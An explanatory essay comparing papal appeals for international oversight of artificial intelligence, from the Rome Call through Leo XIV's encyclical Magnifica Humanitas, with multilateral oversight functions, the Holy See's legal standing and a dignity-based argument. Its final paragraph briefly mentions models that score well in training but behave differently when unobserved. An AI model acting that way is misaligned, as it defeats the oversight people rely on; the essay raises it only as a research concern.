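# Papal calls for international oversight of artificial intelligence, compared with state and multilateral proposals

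## Who speaks for the Catholic Church, and what international oversight means

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), which is about artificial intelligence. He had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Like Pope Francis before him, Leo XIV asks governments to regulate AI together, across borders.

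### Papal texts and their weight

Catholics call the Church's teaching authority the magisterium. A bishop exercises it in his own diocese, and the pope exercises it for the whole Church, alone or together with all the bishops. The pope is assisted by the departments of the Roman Curia, the Vatican's administration, and by academies that bring in outside experts. Neither a cardinal's interview nor a declaration that scientists sign at a Vatican conference is papal teaching, although news reports tend to attribute statements from all these sources to "the Vatican".

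The pope's own words also differ in rank. Four kinds of text matter for AI:

- An encyclical is among the weightiest things a pope writes. Popes use encyclicals to set out teaching at length, though almost never to define a doctrine infallibly.
- A message marks an occasion or greets a particular audience. Francis made his request for a binding AI treaty in his message for the World Day of Peace of 2024. Some messages go out over another signature: in July 2026 Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the pope's secretary of state, signed Leo's message to the AI for Good summit, as Vatican News reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026).
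- A speech addresses the people in the room. Leo gave one on 30 October 2026 to AI researchers whom the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had gathered at the Vatican. The main account is the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).
- A doctrinal note comes from a Vatican department. *Antiqua et Nova*, on artificial and human intelligence, came from two of them in January 2025, with Francis's approval. Documents of the doctrinal office that the pope expressly approves share in his ordinary teaching authority, so a note of this kind can outrank a passing remark by the pope himself.

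Paragraph 25 of *Lumen Gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the nature of the Church, is the usual starting point for judging what papal statements ask of Catholics. *Lumen Gentium* asks for a "religious submission of mind and will" to the pope's teaching even when he is not speaking infallibly. It also gives three signs of how far he means to commit himself: the character of the document, how often he repeats the doctrine, and his manner of speaking.

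The Vatican (1990) distinguished the responses expected of Catholics more finely in *Donum Veritatis*, an instruction on the work of theologians. When the Church infallibly declares that God has revealed something, Catholics owe it the assent of faith. When the Church teaches something definitively because it is closely tied to revelation, they must firmly accept and hold it. Most papal teaching is in neither class and calls for the religious submission that the Council described, which must be inward and not just a matter of keeping quiet.

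The Church also intervenes on open questions, mixing solid principles with what the instruction calls "contingent and conjectural elements". Most papal statements on AI policy look like this. The doctrinal office conceded that such documents may have deficiencies, because bishops and their advisers have not always considered every aspect of a question. A theologian may question their timing, form or even contents. But loyal acceptance remains the rule, and finding the opposite view more probable is not sufficient grounds for disagreeing. The office also rejected the idea that Catholics may ignore whatever the Church has not taught infallibly.

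Under these rules, a Catholic who denied that AI should serve human dignity would be rejecting a principle that popes have taught repeatedly in different settings. A Catholic legislator who thought a network of national regulators would work better than a new inspection agency would be disagreeing about means. The request for some kind of international authority is harder to classify. Popes since 1963 have repeated it, which gives it more weight under the Council's test, but each has also relied on his judgment of world politics at the time, and such judgments can be wrong.

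Readers easily lose sight of these differences. In *A Lost Opportunity*, Samuel Gregg criticised the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church*, a Vatican handbook, for mixing citations from texts of unequal authority without referring to paragraph 25. He thought the omission serious because people often attach major importance to judgments that belong to a particular historical moment. The same can happen with statements on AI, because a sentence from a speech and a paragraph from an encyclical look much alike when a newspaper quotes both.

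In paragraphs 24 and 27 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo presents the Church's social teaching as a source of principles, not technical solutions. "We do not possess technical answers," he told the audience at the launch, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). This is consistent with *Lumen Gentium*, in which the bishops accepted that worldly affairs have their own principles and gave lay people, with their secular training, the main role in ordering them.

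In his October speech, Leo said that the ethical principles for AI are already known but that the world lacks institutions to put them into practice, a need he called "most urgent" in the Associated Press account. The Church, however, claims no special competence to design those institutions.

### The Holy See in international law

Papal teaching does not bind non-Catholics or governments. The pope can reach them by argument, and also through diplomacy, because the Holy See (the pope together with the Church's central government) is a legal person in international law. It sends ambassadors and signs treaties. Vatican City is a separate entity, a very small state created by a 1929 treaty with Italy to give the Holy See its own territory.

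The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer State at the United Nations since 6 April 1964. It has preferred this status to full membership, largely to stay neutral in political disputes. Its present rights come from UN General Assembly resolution 58/314, *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004), reproduced in full in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. Papal diplomats may speak in the General Assembly's general debate, reply to other speakers, and have their papers circulated as official documents. They may co-sponsor a draft resolution only if it refers to the Holy See, and they may not vote or put forward candidates. A papal envoy can therefore argue for an AI treaty in the Assembly but cannot vote on whether to begin negotiating one.

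The Holy See is a full member of some other organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspection body that many proposals for an AI agency take as their model. It also belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. It is only an observer at the International Labour Organization, the World Health Organization and UNESCO. Its full memberships are useful for an argument about oversight because they include several bodies that check what states do with dangerous technology.

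Each treaty specifies who may become a party. A common clause admits members of the UN, of its specialised agencies or of the IAEA, so the Holy See can qualify without belonging to the UN. By 2004 it was a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the main disarmament treaties, the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, the Convention against Torture and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, among others. Regional treaties can be more selective. The Council of Europe opened its 2024 convention on AI to its own members, the European Union and the outside states that had helped negotiate it, including the Holy See.

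A signature of this kind has modest legal effect. It commits the Holy See itself but places no duty on Catholics elsewhere or on any AI company. Its value to a treaty's supporters is mostly diplomatic.

### Four principles

Catholic social teaching is what popes and church councils have taught about society, work, the economy and politics, beginning with *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. Four of its principles recur in the argument over AI.

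The common good means the social conditions that let people, individually and in groups, reach their fulfilment. It is not the sum of private gains. Honest courts, for example, are valuable because they serve everyone, and a society could grow richer on average while losing them.

Subsidiarity is the principle that higher levels of authority should support lower ones and not take over what the lower ones can do for themselves. Pius XI gave it its classic statement in 1931. It also requires higher authorities to help when a family, a town or a state cannot cope alone, although people often cite it against central power.

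Solidarity means that individuals and peoples share responsibility for one another's good. John Paul II described it as a firm commitment rather than a vague feeling of sympathy. It implies that a rich state has obligations to people in other countries.

The universal destination of goods is the principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone. Private property is legitimate but subordinate to that purpose, so an owner's legal title does not settle who should benefit from what he owns.

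These principles can conflict. Solidarity among peoples is a reason to build global institutions, but subsidiarity requires proof that smaller ones could not do the job.

### What oversight can mean

International oversight of AI is any arrangement above the single state that sets rules, checks whether developers and governments keep them, or responds when they do not. People who agree that AI needs it may still have quite different institutions in mind, because the word covers four functions:

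- Setting rules means deciding what developers, users or governments must do or must avoid. States can do this in a treaty, and engineers can do some of it in a technical standard.
- Gathering knowledge means finding out what the technology can do and what harm it causes, and reporting this to governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate and has no power to limit anyone's emissions.
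- Verifying means checking, by inspection, records or technical means, that a party is doing what it declared. Chemical weapons inspectors do this when they visit a plant.
- Enforcing means responding to a breach, for example with fines, trade restrictions, loss of access to a market or an order to repair the damage.

Often no single body does all four. The commission preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions, although the treaty has never entered into force. The Biological Weapons Convention places its member states under a legal prohibition, but no inspectorate checks whether they comply. The IAEA verifies compliance but depends on governments and the UN Security Council to impose serious penalties.

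One sentence of Leo's October speech covers several of the functions. He asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. Shared standards are rules. Independent oversight suggests verifying, though it might mean only expert study. Remedies are one part of enforcement, but compensating someone injured by an AI system is a different task from stopping a developer before the injury. A government could endorse the whole sentence and still support nothing stronger than a panel of scientists and a complaints procedure.

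Rules are either binding or voluntary. A binding rule creates a legal duty. Between states, it is usually a treaty, which generally binds only the states that consent to it. Those states then pass their own laws to apply its terms to companies. A voluntary rule might be a code of conduct, a summit declaration or a company's public pledge. It can change behaviour, since firms care about their reputation and customers may insist that they follow it, but whoever made the promise can drop it without breaking the law.

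A rule can be legally binding without being enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is binding but has no inspectors. A company can make a voluntary promise and let outside auditors check it, and the promise then gets more scrutiny than the treaty for as long as the auditors have access. Any proposal for AI therefore raises two separate questions, which functions it covers and whether anyone has a legal duty to comply.

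### Frontier AI and private control

The most demanding proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models can work as agents, carrying a task through many steps without a person directing each one, and they often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese developers make the best models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and these are some months behind.

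A small number of private firms decide what AI to build, how to test it and when to release it, and those decisions affect people in every country. The Associated Press summarizes Leo's encyclical as calling on developers to work for the common good instead of profit. A firm might do so willingly, but a government that doubts it has few ways to check unless the firm is on its territory. The government can restrict a product in its own market, but it cannot easily inspect a training run abroad or a model that a foreign company uses only in-house. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can send copies across borders like any other file.

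The United States and China could do a great deal by regulating their own AI companies. Someone sceptical of international bodies could argue that they should do that instead, since they have jurisdiction over nearly all the firms that matter. But each country has a motive to go easy on its own companies when it expects the other's to pull ahead. Even a strict American regulator would answer to American voters, so everyone else would depend on rules they had no part in making.

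## What Francis and Leo XIV have asked for

The Vatican first addressed its requests about AI to companies. By the end of 2023, Pope Francis was asking states for a treaty. Leo XIV has since addressed companies and states, as well as parents, teachers and Catholics in general. His requests are broader than the earlier ones, and their legal language is less precise.

None of these texts binds a government or a firm. A voluntary pledge would meet some of the requests in them, but only a treaty would meet the one Francis made in December 2023.

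### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's minister for innovation. Francis did not sign it, but he supported it in a speech that Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president, read for him because he was unwell.

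The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Transparency meant that people should be able to understand how an AI system works. Inclusion meant that designers should consider everyone's needs, so that nobody misses out on the benefits. The signatories called the programme "algor-ethics", a word Francis also used for ethics that engineers build into algorithms from the start.

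Most of the Rome Call concerns what companies should do voluntarily and what schools should teach. In the section on rights, the signatories also asked lawmakers for new forms of regulation for technologies that put human rights at higher risk, such as facial recognition. They wanted developers to explain an algorithm's purpose as well as the criteria behind its decisions. These were the main worries of 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and the Rome Call has nothing specific about general-purpose models.

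Signing was voluntary, and the Rome Call includes no procedure for checking whether signatories comply. A company could sign and then sell a biased hiring tool, and nobody would be responsible for detecting it. The academy worked to widen support instead. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023, the network equipment maker Cisco in April 2024, and representatives of several Asian religions at a ceremony in Hiroshima that July.

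### Francis's appeal for a treaty

Francis went much further in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, which Catholics observe on 1 January. The message is dated 8 December 2023.

Francis argued for a treaty in only a few sentences, in the last part of the message. He wrote that states have a responsibility to regulate AI at home, but that because the technology is global, international organisations can play "a decisive role" in reaching agreements among states and "coordinating their application and enforcement". He therefore urged "the global community of nations" to work together to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". He added that regulation should encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones.

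Francis's wording includes development, so the rules he asked for would apply to companies while they are still building a model. A law on use alone would not cover models that a developer keeps for itself. The phrase "in its many forms" is harder to put into practice, because a single treaty for spam filters, medical scanners and frontier models would either be very general or need separate chapters with different rules. Francis left that problem to the negotiators. He also did not propose a forum for the talks, a minimum number of parties or a way to deal with states that stay out.

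Earlier in the message, Francis wrote that it is not enough to presume that the designers of algorithms will act ethically. The Rome Call had depended on that kind of good faith. He wanted governments and others to strengthen existing bodies, or set up new ones, to examine the ethical issues and protect the rights of people who use AI or are affected by it. He did not say whether these bodies should be national or international, or whether they could compel a company to hand over documents.

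The Holy See's diplomats had been more specific about an institution. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2023, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Vatican's foreign minister, proposed an international organisation for AI that would help countries exchange scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. This is closer to the IAEA's work spreading the benefits of nuclear technology than to its inspections. Gallagher spoke for the Holy See, so his proposal is official diplomacy, but it does not have the standing of a papal message.

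### The G7 speech and *Antiqua et Nova*

On 14 June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He did not repeat his appeal for the treaty there, although his audience included the heads of government of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan, who were especially well placed to act on it.

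He asked the leaders to protect a space for human control over the choices that AI programs make. One of his examples was software that advises judges on whether to let a prisoner serve a sentence at home. He pointed out that such a program works from categories of data and may reproduce prejudices in them, while a person can always change in ways the data do not predict. He also asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, the only specific legal prohibition he requested in the speech.

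Near the end he told the leaders that "the onus is on politics to create the conditions" for the good use of AI. He thought that people of different cultures might not agree on a single set of values but could still find shared principles for settling disputes, and he cited the Rome Call as an example. His remarks are compatible with either a treaty or a summit declaration, the kind of document the G7 usually produces.

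*Antiqua et Nova* followed on 28 January 2025. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote it mainly for people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, priests and bishops, but hoped others would read it too. Most of its 117 paragraphs compare human intelligence with AI or apply Catholic ethics to fields such as medicine, education and war.

It discusses governance only briefly. The two departments wanted regulatory frameworks to ensure that "all legal entities remain accountable for the use of AI" and for its consequences, with safeguards for transparency and privacy. A legal entity can be a company or a public body, so this amounts to a demand that an identifiable organization with assets always answer for what a system does. They were also concerned that a few powerful companies control the main AI applications.

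The departments listed who should act, from individual users and families through civil society, companies and governments to international organisations. Under the principle of subsidiarity, each should act at its own proper level, so international bodies are one group among many. The note repeats the moral concerns of Francis's peace message but covers the institutions that might act on them in much less detail.

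### Leo's first requests, in 2025

On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who had responded to the first great industrial revolution. He said that developments in AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. He did not request any policy in that speech.

The first call came on 10 July, in Leo's message to the AI for Good summit, an annual Geneva meeting that the UN's telecommunications agency organises. Cardinal Parolin signed the message, and according to the Vatican City State website, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer at the UN in Geneva, read it out on the summit's AI Governance Day. The message, as quoted in Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Pope* (2025), encourages participants "to establish a coordinated local and global governance of AI" on the basis of human dignity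 and fundamental freedoms. Leo also wanted an assessment of the ethical stakes as AI systems adapt and make technical choices by themselves, and of the duties needed to protect human values.

"Governance" is a much broader term than "treaty" and can include laws, technical standards, company policies and informal cooperation among regulators. "Coordinated" means that these should fit together, which is a weaker demand than a single set of rules. Leo went further than the Rome Call by asking for arrangements at the global level, but a government could have met his request without signing anything.

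His request in November was narrower and easier to act on. He told a conference on children and AI that governments and international organisations had a responsibility to make policies that protect minors. He mentioned updating data protection laws, which a parliament could start on immediately, and promoting ethical standards for how companies develop and use AI.

On 5 December Leo received members of a Catholic business foundation and a group of Catholic research universities, who were holding a conference on AI and the environment. In his speech, published as *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference* (2025), he asked how people could ensure that AI serves the common good and does not just concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. His answer relied on cooperation among politicians, businesses, schools, citizens and religious communities, with no special role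 for international institutions.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is meant for a much larger audience than the summit messages. In paragraph 16, Leo XIV addresses Catholics, other Christians and "all men and women of goodwill". This audience includes governments and anyone who uses or builds AI, and Leo gives each of them something to do.

He first asks for regulation in paragraph 5, where he calls it necessary to establish "adequate regulatory tools capable of upholding justice" and of curbing the distortions that technological power causes. He adds that "the issue is not limited to regulation". He writes that states used to be mostly responsible for guiding innovation, but that it is now driven by private and often transnational companies with more resources than many governments. This makes technological power harder to direct toward the common good.

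Leo's claim that many governments are weaker than the firms creates a difficulty for any treaty, because governments would have to apply its rules to the firms under their jurisdiction.

The more specific requests are spread over the later chapters:

- In paragraph 64 Leo asks for more effective international institutions. The wording assumes that the world already has some and that they do not work well enough.
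- In paragraph 106 he asks for legal frameworks and independent oversight. A company's own ethics board would not meet this request, because it is not independent of the company.
- In paragraphs 106 and 107 he asks for a slower pace.
- In paragraph 155 he asks for shared regulations "at the international level".
- In paragraph 200 he asks for a shared framework on arms.

These requests leave governments considerable freedom. States could share regulations by signing a treaty, passing similar laws separately, or agreeing to recognise each other's safety tests. A national regulator could provide independent oversight of a company, but it would be less independent if the government that appoints it is also the company's customer or wants the company to beat foreign rivals. Taken together, paragraphs 106 and 155 give Catholics a reason to want some oversight from outside a developer's home country,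 although Leo leaves its form to others.

The request to slow down is harder to classify because a slower pace is a result, whereas setting rules, gathering knowledge, verifying and enforcing are things an institution does. A developer that slows down alone can lose ground to its competitors. For all of them to slow down together, somebody has to decide what counts as slow enough, perhaps by limiting the size of training runs or requiring a testing period before release. Each developer would then need some assurance that the others were complying. Of all Leo's requests, this one probably depends most on verification, because a developer could gain a great deal by secretly breaking the agreed limits.

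In the introduction, Leo also contrasts two building projects from the Bible to show how he thinks people should work together. At Babel, people with "a single language, a single technology, a single direction" built a tower out of pride and ended up scattered. In Jerusalem after the exile, Nehemiah gave each family its own section of the city wall to rebuild. Leo notes that Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above". In paragraph 13 he applies the story to the present, saying that scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, educators, legislators and religious communities each have their own section.

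Nehemiah's story does not really support a warning against a powerful central agency for AI. He listened to the families, but he also coordinated their work so that the sections of the wall met, dealt with opponents, and asked the Persian king for permission before he started. In the Babel story, Leo rejects uniformity in the service of pride. An international inspectorate could avoid that fault or fall into it, depending on who ran it and for whose benefit.

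Other requests in the introduction need no new institution. Paragraph 14 recommends responsible planning, assessments of the human and social impact of technology, the inclusion of vulnerable people and the teaching of digital skills. A company or a city council could already carry out such an assessment. Leo returns to relations between states in the fifth chapter, where he discusses what he calls the crisis of multilateralism and, near the end, the need for diplomacy. His AI policy is therefore part of a wider appeal for states to keep working through common institutions.

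### The launch and Anthropic's part in it

Popes usually leave the presentation of an encyclical to cardinals and invited experts, but Leo attended this one, in the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May 2026, and spoke last. The other speakers included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for research into what happens inside neural networks. The US bishops' conference's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* called him one of the most anticipated speakers.

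Leo thanked Olah by name. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he accepted "in the name of the Church" Olah's "invitation to walk together", to listen and to speak. He called it a sign of hope that people could listen to one another "with our differences".

An obvious objection to this arrangement is that the Vatican lent its moral authority to a business it was asking governments to restrain, and so weakened its request. Anthropic is one of the private, transnational developers whose power Leo describes as a problem, and it gained a place beside the pope on the day he published his criticism. The company could use the occasion to present itself as the responsible firm in its industry. A leading developer may also have commercial reasons to welcome regulation, if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals cannot.

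The reply is that the Church cannot persuade the people who build AI without talking to them. According to the USCCB, church leaders had been meeting executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn for nearly a decade, in what are known as the Minerva Dialogues. Microsoft and IBM had signed the Rome Call. The invitation to speak also gave Anthropic no formal say in the encyclical, which Leo had signed ten days before.

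The date of the signature does not rule out earlier influence. Leo said at the launch that the encyclical had grown out of listening, and he mentioned scientists and engineers first, before political leaders, public officials, parents and teachers. But influence of that kind should show in the text, and paragraph 5 instead treats the size and private character of the companies' power as a reason for regulation. The objection is stronger as a point about appearances. Someone who saw only a photograph of the event, and didn't hear Leo's remark about differences, might well conclude that the Vatican had endorsed one company.

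### Geneva, Paris and Rome after the encyclical

The AI for Good summit met again in July 2026, and Parolin again signed a message on Leo's behalf. The Vatican City State website reported that Balestrero read it out. In the short *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) assures participants of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue", explains what led him to write the encyclical and promises his prayers. He does not ask for a law, a treaty or an institution.

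The year before, Leo had asked the same summit for coordinated global governance. The Geneva message introduced a video about the encyclical, which explains the change more simply than a retreat would. Leo was directing participants to the requests he had published six weeks earlier. Still, the message gave diplomats nothing new to quote in favour of an AI treaty.

On 25 September, Leo made the first papal visit since 1980 to the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. UNESCO has 194 member states, and the Holy See has been a permanent observer without a vote since 1952, according to *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’* (Arocho Esteves, 2026). A few hours before the visit, Leo had warned President Emmanuel Macron about a "paradise of machines" invading daily life.

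The official Italian text of the speech, *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), begins with Leo telling the delegates that building a just world together is the foundation of international cooperation. He described UNESCO as a privileged partner of the Holy See in serving the common good, and invited them to see it as a place where humanity reflects on itself, its history and its future, as well as a distinguished international body. That is a generous view of an organisation that mainly produces research, education programmes and standards that states apply for themselves.

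Leo XIV said that efforts on AI must ensure that "new technologies remain at the service of the human person" and do not become another instrument of domination (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*). He found it paradoxical that people call computers intelligent while judging human lives by efficiency and discarding those who no longer seem productive. AI can correlate data, he said, but it cannot answer questions about the meaning of life.

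Leo also asked the international community to pay particular attention to children and young people, whose vulnerability "must never become an opportunity for exploitation". He wanted technology to help them learn and make friends, and to protect their freedom to think for themselves. Stanciuc reports that he praised UNESCO's training in media and digital literacy. These requests suit UNESCO, which could not inspect a data centre but can distribute good teaching materials.

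Leo returned to the subject of institutions five weeks later, in his October speech to AI researchers in Rome. Of his statements after the encyclical, this speech is the most useful to someone designing a regulator. As a speech, it carries less weight than paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he had already asked for independent oversight.

### What the requests cover

The table sorts the main requests by the functions of oversight that their wording touches.

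| Request | Addressed to | What agreement would commit them to | Functions touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call, February 2020 | Companies, public bodies, later religious leaders | A voluntary pledge | Rules |
| Francis, peace message for 2024 | All states | A binding treaty, and bodies to examine ethical issues | Rules, knowledge, enforcement |
| Francis, G7 speech, June 2024 | Heads of government | Human control over AI decisions, and a ban on one class of weapon | Rules |
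| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | Catholic educators and clergy, then everyone | Regulation that keeps legal entities accountable | Rules, some enforcement |
| Leo, AI for Good, July 2025 | Governments, UN agencies, industry | Coordinated governance in any form | Rules, knowledge |
| Leo XIV, encyclical, May 2026 | Everyone of goodwill | Laws, better international institutions, independent oversight, a slower pace | Rules, knowledge, some verification |
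| Leo XIV, AI for Good, July 2026 | Summit participants | Dialogue | None |
| Leo XIV, UNESCO, September 2026 | UNESCO's member states | Technology that serves people, and protection of children | Rules, in general terms |
| Leo, speech to researchers, October 2026 | AI researchers | Shared standards, independent oversight, accountability | Rules, some verification and enforcement |

Nearly every entry includes rules, which fits the Church's view of itself as a teacher of principles. Knowledge comes up less often, mostly as ethical assessment. Measuring what a new model can do, such as whether it could help someone attack a power grid, is a different job that requires engineers with access to the model. The popes say little about this kind of measurement, even though a regulator cannot tell which models need rules without it.

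Verification has the weakest support, since it depends on the phrase "independent oversight". The phrase does not specify who would inspect, what they could see or how often they would come. Arms control negotiators have tended to spend years on these points.

Francis and Leo say slightly more about enforcement. Francis expected international organisations to help coordinate it, and Leo's October speech includes remedies for people harmed by AI. Neither request includes a specific penalty for a breach, so a government that accepted every line in the table would still have to decide whether to fine an offending company, cut off its supply of chips or take it to court.

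### Whether Leo kept the request for a treaty

Francis's peace message of December 2023 is the only request in the table for a binding treaty on AI as a whole. Leo has asked for governance, frameworks, institutions, standards and regulations, but he has not built his appeal around a single agreement.

Leo's position is better described as a broadening of Francis's request than as a rejection of the treaty. He asks for the result that a treaty is supposed to produce and lets governments choose the means. Shared regulations at the international level could well take the form of a treaty, and nothing in his wording withdraws what Francis asked for. Francis himself left the treaty out when he spoke to the G7, only six months after proposing it.

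Leo may have had good reasons for the looser language. One treaty covering all of AI would take years to negotiate, and the technology would change in the meantime. Several narrower agreements might come into force sooner. A single treaty also fits poorly with the emphasis on many levels of responsibility, already present in *Antiqua et Nova*. Leo has not given these as his reasons, however. The drawback of the looser language is that governments can easily say they support "governance" while opposing every binding proposal, whereas they would find it harder to claim falsely that they had adopted a binding treaty.

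The difference also affects how much weight Catholics should give each request under the Council's test, in which repetition counts. Francis and Leo have both asked repeatedly, in several kinds of text, for rules that cross borders, and Leo has included the request in an encyclical. The request for one comprehensive treaty appears mainly in a few sentences of a peace message by Francis. A Vatican diplomat arguing for such a treaty at the UN can still quote those sentences, but would have to cite Francis rather than Leo.

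## The argument from human dignity

Francis and Leo XIV both rest their requests on human dignity. In Catholic teaching this means above all ontological dignity, the worth that every human being has simply by existing. Leo does not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, and its parts lie far apart in *Magnifica Humanitas*, but they fit together in this order:

1. Every person has a worth that does not depend on ability or output (paragraphs 50 to 53).
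2. An AI system that sorts people puts into practice somebody's choices about whose life counts (102 to 104).
3. Somebody identifiable must answer for those choices (105).
4. The companies that make the choices are often beyond the control of any single state (5 and 95).
5. Public oversight of AI must therefore reach across borders.

*Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration that the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith took five years to prepare, is the Vatican's fullest defence of the claim about human worth. It argues that if others gave people dignity because of their gifts or qualities, others could also take it away. It therefore accepts membership of the human species as the only condition for having rights. It rejects the view that only those who can reason have rights, because that would exclude unborn children, some people with mental disabilities and some dependent old people.

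To illustrate the claim about sorting, suppose a city uses software to look for fraud in housing benefit applications. Of 100,000 applicants, 1,000 are cheating. The software scores each applicant's risk, and the city refuses anyone who scores above a cut-off. A high cut-off stops 600 cheats and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the honest applicants, or 990 people. A lower one stops 900 cheats and wrongly refuses 5 per cent, or 4,950 people. Lowering the cut-off therefore means refusing about thirteen more honest people for each extra cheat stopped.

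The data cannot show whether that trade-off is fair. Someone at the city or the software company has to decide, and may not notice that the decision is a moral one. The engineers make other choices earlier, such as which past cases to train the software on and what to count as fraud.

Leo does not object to all sorting. In the National Catholic Register's *'A Hopeful Document'*, Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, says the encyclical's central question is whether AI helps communities become more humane, just and participatory, or fosters exclusion and control. A city could use the same software to find people who are entitled to a benefit but have never applied for it.

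### Four senses of dignity and one refusal

In paragraph 52 Leo distinguishes four senses of dignity, which the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith had set out two years earlier. Every person has ontological dignity and cannot lose it under any circumstances. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a torturer can lose it while keeping his ontological dignity. Social dignity concerns living conditions. People in extreme poverty live in an "undignified" way, but saying so is not a judgment on them. Existential dignity concerns how people experience their own lives, and someone with enough money may still find life undignified because of illness, addiction or violence at home.

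One of the 4,950 honest applicants whom the city refused might be a woman with two children who is behind on her rent. She receives a letter with no reasons in it. The clerk at the counter can see her score but cannot change it, and she cannot appeal.

The city has acted as if she had no ontological dignity, although nothing can reduce that dignity. Leo writes in paragraph 104 that a system that excludes people "without the possibility of appeal" has already introduced criteria that contradict human dignity. The wrong is the same whether or not she finds the money elsewhere, and a millionaire would suffer it too if a bank's software refused him in the same way.

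The injury to her social dignity does depend on the money. If she loses her home, she and her children will lack something they need to live decently. The millionaire suffers no such injury. Injury to existential dignity is harder to predict, since one applicant may feel humiliated and another only annoyed, and a regulator could hardly base a rule on that difference.

Moral dignity gives the least obvious result. The woman's is intact because she has done nothing wrong, although someone reading the fraud score might think otherwise. The officials and engineers put their own moral dignity in question when they set up a procedure in which nobody had to listen to her.

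The main remedy that follows from paragraphs 104 and 105 is an appeal to a person who can see the reasons for the decision and reverse it, together with an identifiable party responsible for the system. If the refusal was a mistake, the city must also pay the applicant the benefit. But dignity does not entitle every applicant to approval. A bank may refuse a loan that the borrower could not repay, as long as it judges the application fairly and the borrower can challenge the result. Welfare is different because a person may depend on it for food or shelter. In that case, social dignity gives her a claim to help even when the software has applied its rules correctly.

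An appeal alone is still not enough. In the same sentence of paragraph 104, Leo also condemns a system that "treats some lives as less worthy". If the software marks down everyone from a poor district, an appeal officer who uses the same criteria will repeat the injustice. Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV’s Magnifica Humanitas* takes the paragraph to mean that ethics enter at the design stage, before a system is used. Somebody therefore has to examine the system before the city switches it on, and the woman at the counter cannot do that. Her individual right thus becomes a reason for public oversight, which fits Leo's request for independent oversight in paragraph 106.

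### The criticism of AI alignment

Leo extends the same concern to general-purpose models in paragraph 107. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims and keep to the values that people intend. Developers do this largely through training. People, or other models working from written principles, compare a model's possible answers, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Whoever writes the principles influences what the model tells users everywhere.

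Someone in Lagos and someone in Toronto might both ask a chatbot whether their dying father should consider assisted suicide. Nigeria forbids it and Canada permits it, and families in either country may disagree strongly. The developer's guidelines affect whether the model stays neutral, discourages the idea or simply explains the law. Neither family helped write those guidelines, and they may not know the guidelines exist.

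Leo does not reject alignment, but he writes that it also requires "the possibility of openly discussing the ethical frameworks involved" and of holding them to shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he warns, a small group of developers will build its own morality into the models as an "invisible infrastructure". He concludes that making AI more moral is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom singles out Leo's paragraph as a highlight.

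Alignment researchers can answer that Leo has skipped a harder problem. Much of their work concerns whether developers can reliably give a model any intended values. A model may learn to produce answers that score well in training but behave differently when nobody is checking. The developer's choice of morality then matters less, because the model does not follow it. A fair committee representing every country would face the same technical problem as a company board.

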